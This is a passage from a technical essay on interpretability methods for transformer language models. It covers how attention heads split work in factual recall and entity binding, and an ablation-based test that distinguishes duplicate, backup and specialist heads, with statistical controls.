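A head's output is a weighted sum over earlier positions, so its direct effect on "Italy" can be split into a part from the subject and a part from the relation. Chughtai and colleagues called a head a subject head if the subject part was, on average, more than ten times the relation part, and a relation head if the reverse was true. They called the rest mixed heads.

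| Component | Source of its contribution | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | "Colosseum" | Facts about the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome" |
| Relation heads | "is in the country of" | Many countries, such as "Italy" and "Spain" |
| Mixed heads | Both | Many of the same answers, with extra support for "Italy" |
| MLP layers at the last position | Not separated by source | Many countries |

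"Italy" receives support from every row, so it gets the most support overall even though most of these components couldn't identify it alone. The subject heads support facts about the subject even when they are irrelevant to the prompt. After "Michael Jordan is from the country of", for example, one still adds substantial support for "basketball". The relation heads support roughly the same countries whatever the subject is. Patching the top few relation heads didn't reduce performance on average, which suggests that they carry little information about the subject.

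Chughtai and colleagues explain the principle with a model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One component adds 1 to the score if the number is divisible by 2, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. A positive score means "yes". The number 6 gets 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, while 4 gets 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. If either component is removed, 6 also gets −0.5 and the answer is wrong. The contributions add up, but a test of only the final answer would make them look like an AND gate.

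Their definition of "additive" requires the components to support noticeably different sets of answers, and explicitly excludes two identical components that make the model more confident. Singh and colleagues use the same word for induction heads that do nearly the same thing, so we can't tell from the word alone whether components are duplicates.

Subject heads and relation heads act together on the same prompt, and neither group is a spare for the other. The subject heads also specialize somewhat by input. One of them, 22.17, supports "basketball" but not other sports, so it would appear to do little on a set of prompts about footballers.

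The logit difference between "Italy" and "Spain" would largely miss the relation heads, just as the logit difference in IOI misses a head that only signals that a name comes next. Chughtai and colleagues criticize the IOI experiments for not explaining how the model predicts that a name comes next.

The main evidence is direct effects measured on a small, handwritten set of facts, so it is weaker evidence about how the model would perform without each component. Chughtai and colleagues found similar mechanisms in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other sizes of Pythia, although preliminary results suggest that relation heads in larger models depend more on the subject.

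### Position and other cues in entity binding

Entity binding tasks can pair people with foods as well as boxes with their contents. After reading "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", a model has to say what Tim loves. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) distinguishes three ways to find the answer. A positional mechanism retrieves whatever is in the fourth pair. A lexical mechanism retrieves the item paired with "Tim". A reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the word "tea" itself, which an earlier step has already found.

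All three normally lead to "tea", so the researchers needed inputs on which they disagree. They used a second prompt, "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", with a question about what Ann loves. They then took the residual stream at the last position of this prompt and inserted it into the run on the first prompt. The model's new answer reveals which information it was using:

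| Information transferred from the second prompt | Answer on the first prompt |
|---|---|
| Position (the second pair) | "jam" |
| The name in the question ("Ann") | "ale" |
| A pointer to the answer ("pie") | "pie" |
| None of these | "tea" |

The model could also output "pie" because its next word was already determined before the transfer, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues report a separate experiment that supports a reflexive mechanism.

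In Gemma-2-2B, with lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism largely determined the answer when it pointed to the first or last group, but it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle of the list. Many of the other answers came from groups near the transferred position, which suggests that the model's information about position is imprecise there. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms, which pointed to specific items, had more influence in the middle.

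The possible mechanisms also depend on the question. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model has to retrieve "Tim", which comes before "tea" in the text. Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so the model can't have stored anything about tea at "Tim", and the lexical mechanism can't use "tea" to find it. A pointer to "Tim" avoids this problem.

The same general pattern appeared in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. A model combining all three mechanisms had 95% agreement with the language models' actual next-word probabilities. Several mechanisms can thus contribute to one answer in proportions that vary with the input, whereas head 5.1 is almost completely inactive after short repeats.

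Some earlier studies used lists of only two or three groups, where the positional mechanism explains the model's behaviour well. A component that served only the lexical mechanism could have looked redundant in those studies even if it mattered in the middle of a longer list. However, Gur-Arieh and colleagues transferred the whole residual stream, so their main experiment doesn't show whether the three mechanisms use different heads.

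The circuits that Rai and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-7B also change with the position of the item being asked about. Their circuit for questions about the first item scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Circuits for neighbouring positions overlapped by 0.60 to 0.76, while those for the first and eighth positions overlapped by 0.41.

The circuits for the first and last positions were the least alike, though we might have expected them to be similar if the positional mechanism dominates at both ends of a list. The model may use different connections to carry out the same mechanism at different positions, or a list of eight may be too short for the other mechanisms to matter as much as they do in a list of 20. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to run both experiments on the same prompts and then remove individual heads at each position.

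## A test that tells duplicates, backups and specialists apart

Most experiments so far have removed heads either together on one mixed set of inputs or one at a time on several kinds of input. A researcher has to remove heads together on several kinds of input to tell duplicates, backups and specialists apart.

### Two heads and two groups of inputs

The test uses two heads, A and B, and two subsets of a task's inputs, X and Y. For IOI, X and Y could be the ABBA and BABA sentences. The test measures the average logit difference on each subset in the intact model, with only A removed, with only B removed, and with both removed.

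The numbers below are made up for illustration. The intact model's logit difference is 3.0 on both subsets, and each cell gives the value on X, then on Y.

| Pattern | Without A | Without B | Without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B are duplicates | 2.0 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0 / 0 |
| B is a backup for A | 2.8 / 2.8 | 3.0 / 3.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | +1.8 / +1.8 |
| A specializes in X, B in Y | 1.0 / 3.0 | 3.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0 / 0 |
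| B is a backup on X and the main head on Y | 2.8 / 3.0 | 3.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | +1.8 / 0 |

The interaction is the joint loss minus the sum of the single losses. When B is a backup, the loss is 0.2 from removing A, 0 from removing B and 2.0 from removing both, so the interaction is 2.0 − 0.2 − 0 = +1.8. For the duplicates it is 2.0 − 1.0 − 1.0 = 0. For the specialists on X, removing A alone causes the full loss of 2.0, so the interaction is 2.0 − 2.0 − 0 = 0. On Y, removing B alone causes the full loss, and the interaction is again 0.

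A researcher who tested only X would get 2.8, 3.0 and 1.0 in both the second and fourth rows, and would probably conclude that B is a spare. But in the fourth row, removing B causes a drop of 2.0 logits on Y.

Averaging over both subsets doesn't solve the problem. With equal numbers of inputs from X and Y, the fourth row becomes 2.9 without A, 2.0 without B and 1.0 without both, and the interaction falls to +0.9. From these averages, B looks like the main head and A like a partial backup for it, which is true on neither subset. If Y makes up 10% of the mixture, removing A alone loses 0.18 and removing B alone loses 0.20, so the heads look interchangeable. The averages for the specialists are even more misleading, because in an equal mixture they are 2.0, 2.0 and 1.0, the same as for the duplicates.

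### What the ablations leave open

The interaction is symmetric, so a value of +1.8 doesn't show which head is the backup. The only hint in the second row is the loss of 0.2 when A is removed. Two duplicates could produce almost the same numbers if later components need only one of them.

We can separate these cases with a fifth measurement, in which we remove A while holding B at its output from the intact model, as *Conditional Co-Ablation* did with groups of heads. If B only becomes active when A is removed, holding it fixed stops it from compensating, and the logit difference drops to about 1.0. If B was already doing the same work as A, its original output keeps the logit difference near 2.8. Real heads may fall in between, since a head like 10.6 already contributes a little in the intact model.

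The first row is ambiguous too. When two heads' contributions add up, their interaction is zero whether they do the same work or, like the subject heads and relation heads in factual recall, different work. Before calling two heads duplicates, a researcher should check that they attend to the same tokens and support the same answers.

A positive interaction can also occur without redundancy. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that removing the negative name mover 10.7 raises the logit difference by 1.25, but by only 0.62 if S-inhibition head 8.6 has already been removed. The interaction is therefore +0.63, although neither head is a spare for the other. The improvement from removing 10.7 alone is a sign that the positive interaction may not mean redundancy.

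When one head depends on another's output, their interaction is negative, because removing one means that removing the other does less additional damage. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate token, induction or previous token head, and every interaction was negative, between −0.004 and −0.503.

If two heads are redundant in some circumstances and depend on each other in others, a single signed number can hide both effects. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) reports redundancy and synergy separately for ten heads of the IOI circuit. Duplicate token and induction heads had a redundancy of 0.226 and no synergy. Induction and S-inhibition heads had a synergy of 0.383 and almost no redundancy, which is consistent with the negative interactions above.

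Finally, a third head may compensate when both A and B are removed, so a logit difference that stays at 3.0 throughout doesn't prove that either head is irrelevant. Letting A or B stand for a group of heads can help, as in the earlier test that removed the primary and backup name movers together.

### Choosing the subsets

Subsets chosen beforehand are easier to interpret if they differ in only one way. Rai and colleagues compared ABBA with BABA sentences and active with passive ones, but not BABA with passive sentences, because those differ in both word order and voice. If X and Y differ in several ways, a researcher may attribute a real difference in the results to the wrong property. The difference will then disappear when only that property is varied.

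The model should also perform about equally well on both subsets. In Rai and colleagues' tests, GPT-2 small was right on 98.8% of ABBA prompts and 99.6% of BABA prompts, but on only 60.8% of prompts with three people and 68.4% of prompts with a filler sentence. A head may seem unimportant on the harder prompts because the model's lead for the correct answer is already small. If nearly every head seems less important on the same subset, difficulty is a more likely explanation than specialization.

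Clustering can find groups that nobody thought of, but the clusters mean little if random groups of the same size differ just as much. The result is also circular if the inputs were grouped by how much B matters on them, because B will then necessarily matter more in one group.

For both methods, the prompts used to choose the subsets and heads should be separate from those used to measure them, because an effect that was partly noise will shrink on held-out prompts. Rai and colleagues split each of their mixtures into 60% for finding circuits, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. Changing only the names in a template is a fairly weak test, so some of the held-out prompts should use templates that were not used for selection.

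### Checking the ablation

A result that appears under only one type of ablation may come from the replacement rather than the head. *Conditional Co-Ablation* repeated its ranking with four replacements: zeros, an average, the head's output at another position or prompt, and random values with the head's usual mean and spread. The AUC for finding the known backups stayed between 0.941 and 0.974. Ranking heads by their single ablations gave AUCs from 0.603 to 0.753, so a head's individual effect seems to depend more on the replacement than the growth in its effect does.

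The researchers also drew each random replacement once and used it both with and without the primary heads. If they had drawn a new one each time, the interaction would have included the difference between the two draws. For the same reason, A's replacement in the two-head test should be identical whether or not B is present.

When inputs are split into subsets, the result of mean ablation can depend on which inputs are averaged. Suppose a head signals that the answer is the first name in every ABBA sentence and the second name in every BABA sentence. Replacing its output with a separate average for each subset would preserve this signal, so the head would appear to do nothing on either subset. An average over both subsets would remove the distinction. If ablating a head has an effect with the pooled average but not with separate ones, the head's contribution is probably constant within each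 subset.

The replacement also has to be different enough from the original. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove a limit on the interaction between a component and the rest of the model, which for a smooth function is

|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_R‖ · κ

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output and δ_R is the change in everything that bypasses it. The factor κ is the largest curvature of the logit difference as a function of the residual stream. If the replacement comes from a very similar input, both changes are small and so is the interaction.

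In GPT-2 small, interactions on IOI almost disappeared when the altered sentences swapped the two names. Noising and denoising then ranked heads similarly, with a correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.51 when the altered sentences used three unrelated names. The proof is about one component and its surroundings, but the same reasoning applies to two heads, so an interaction near zero is weak evidence of independence if the replacement barely changed either head's output.

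LayerNorm's rescaling can produce an interaction even if B does not respond. To rule this out, *Conditional Co-Ablation* recorded the scaling factors in the intact model and reused them during the ablations. As a check, freezing the factors without ablating anything reproduced the model's logits to within 0.001. With the factors frozen, the known backups kept 81% of the growth in their effect, while the average growth for other heads went from about zero to slightly negative. An interaction that vanishes under this control comes from rescaling.

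Matched control heads show how much change to expect from heads that are not backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* compared its second set of five suspected backups, chosen from the intact model, with heads in the same layers that had similar effects when removed alone. Removing the primary heads increased the outputs of the suspected backups by 15.9% and those of the controls by 9.1%, so a larger output is not enough to identify a backup. The effect on the task separated the groups more clearly. With the primary heads still removed, removing the suspected backups lowered the logit difference by 0.197, whereas removing the controls raised it by 0.062.

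In the two-head test, the researcher would replace B with a control head from the same layer, then replace A with a head whose removal does similar damage. If the interaction stays much the same, it isn't specific to A and B.

### Intervals and many comparisons

The interaction can be calculated separately for each prompt x:

i(x) = m_A(x) + m_B(x) − m₀(x) − m_AB(x)

where m₀ is the intact logit difference and the other terms are the values without A, without B and without both. This is the same quantity as the joint loss minus the single losses. Because all four values come from the same prompt, much of the variation between prompts cancels out.

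Resampling the prompts then gives an interval for each subset. If a subset contains several templates, the researcher should resample the templates first, then the prompts within them, since prompts from one template tend to behave alike. If this makes the interval much wider, the result may depend on one or two templates. *Conditional Co-Ablation* used a similar two-stage method to combine results across mechanisms and templates.

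A claim of specialization also needs an interval for the difference in effect between the subsets. Suppose removing B reduces performance by 0.30 ± 0.20 logits on X and 0.15 ± 0.20 on Y. Only the first interval excludes zero, but the difference is 0.15 ± 0.28, which isn't enough to conclude that B matters more on X.

Reporting how many prompts show the effect also helps. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that ablating all of the model's heads did less damage on average than ablating the IOI circuit alone, and that it did less damage on 860 of their 1,000 prompts. If only 20 prompts had produced that average, they might have been a subset worth testing separately.

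Pairing the three primary name movers with the eight backups on two subsets gives 48 interactions to test. At a significance threshold of 0.05, chance would produce about 2.4 false positives. Testing all 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small on two subsets would produce about 1,030. These false positives are typically scattered across unrelated heads and don't recur on held-out prompts. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which for 48 tests gives about 0.001.

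Interpretability research offers little specific guidance on this correction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) covers the related problem of methods that find convincing patterns in random computation. Its title alludes to a brain-imaging study in which a dead fish appeared to show brain activity until the researchers corrected for multiple tests. It recommends comparing a result with results from null models, such as networks with random weights or data with shuffled labels. The p-value is

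p = (1 + number of null results at least as large as the real one) / (1 + B)

where B is the number of null results. Adding 1 to both parts keeps the rate of false positives at or below the chosen threshold.

For a difference between X and Y, the null that takes the least compute comes from shuffling which prompts belong to which subset, since this requires no further runs of the model. With B shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(1 + B), so reaching a threshold of 0.05/48 takes at least 959 shuffles. Comparing against a model with random weights requires new runs and is a less demanding test, because a trained model can differ from an untrained one for many reasons unrelated to the proposed explanation.

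### What to call the result

If the controls hold, the results permit the following descriptions:

| Result | Wording |
|---|---|
| Little loss without B on X, with no other ablations | "Removing B alone has little effect on X" |
| Positive interaction on X, and most of the repair disappears when B is frozen | "B is a backup for A on X" |
| Positive interaction on X, and B's original output is enough without A | "A and B are duplicates on X, and either is enough" |
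| Losses add up on X, and both heads attend to and write the same things | "A and B are duplicates on X, and both contribute" |
| Larger loss without B on Y than on X, with an interval for the difference that excludes zero | "B matters more on Y than on X" |
| The same, with any loss on X too small to matter | "B specializes in Y, compared with X" |
| B passes the backup test on X, and removing B alone does damage on Y | "B is a backup for A on X and needed on Y" |
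| No clear loss in any condition on X or Y | "We found no effect on X or Y larger than" the smallest loss the test could have detected |

The table has no "redundant" label without a specified set of inputs because none of these results would justify one. "Backup on these inputs" is more accurate and leaves open what the head does on other inputs.

Head 10.2 in GPT-2 small is the closest example of a backup that is also needed on other inputs. *Conditional Co-Ablation* removed the primary name movers and then froze each remaining head in turn on IOI, but it reports only how the results correlated with its ranking, not the result for 10.2. Kissane and colleagues tested digit copying and URL completion without 10.2, but they left the primary name movers in place. The safest description for now is that 10.2 matters more on IOI when the primary name movers are missing, and also helps copy digits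 and complete URLs in the intact model.
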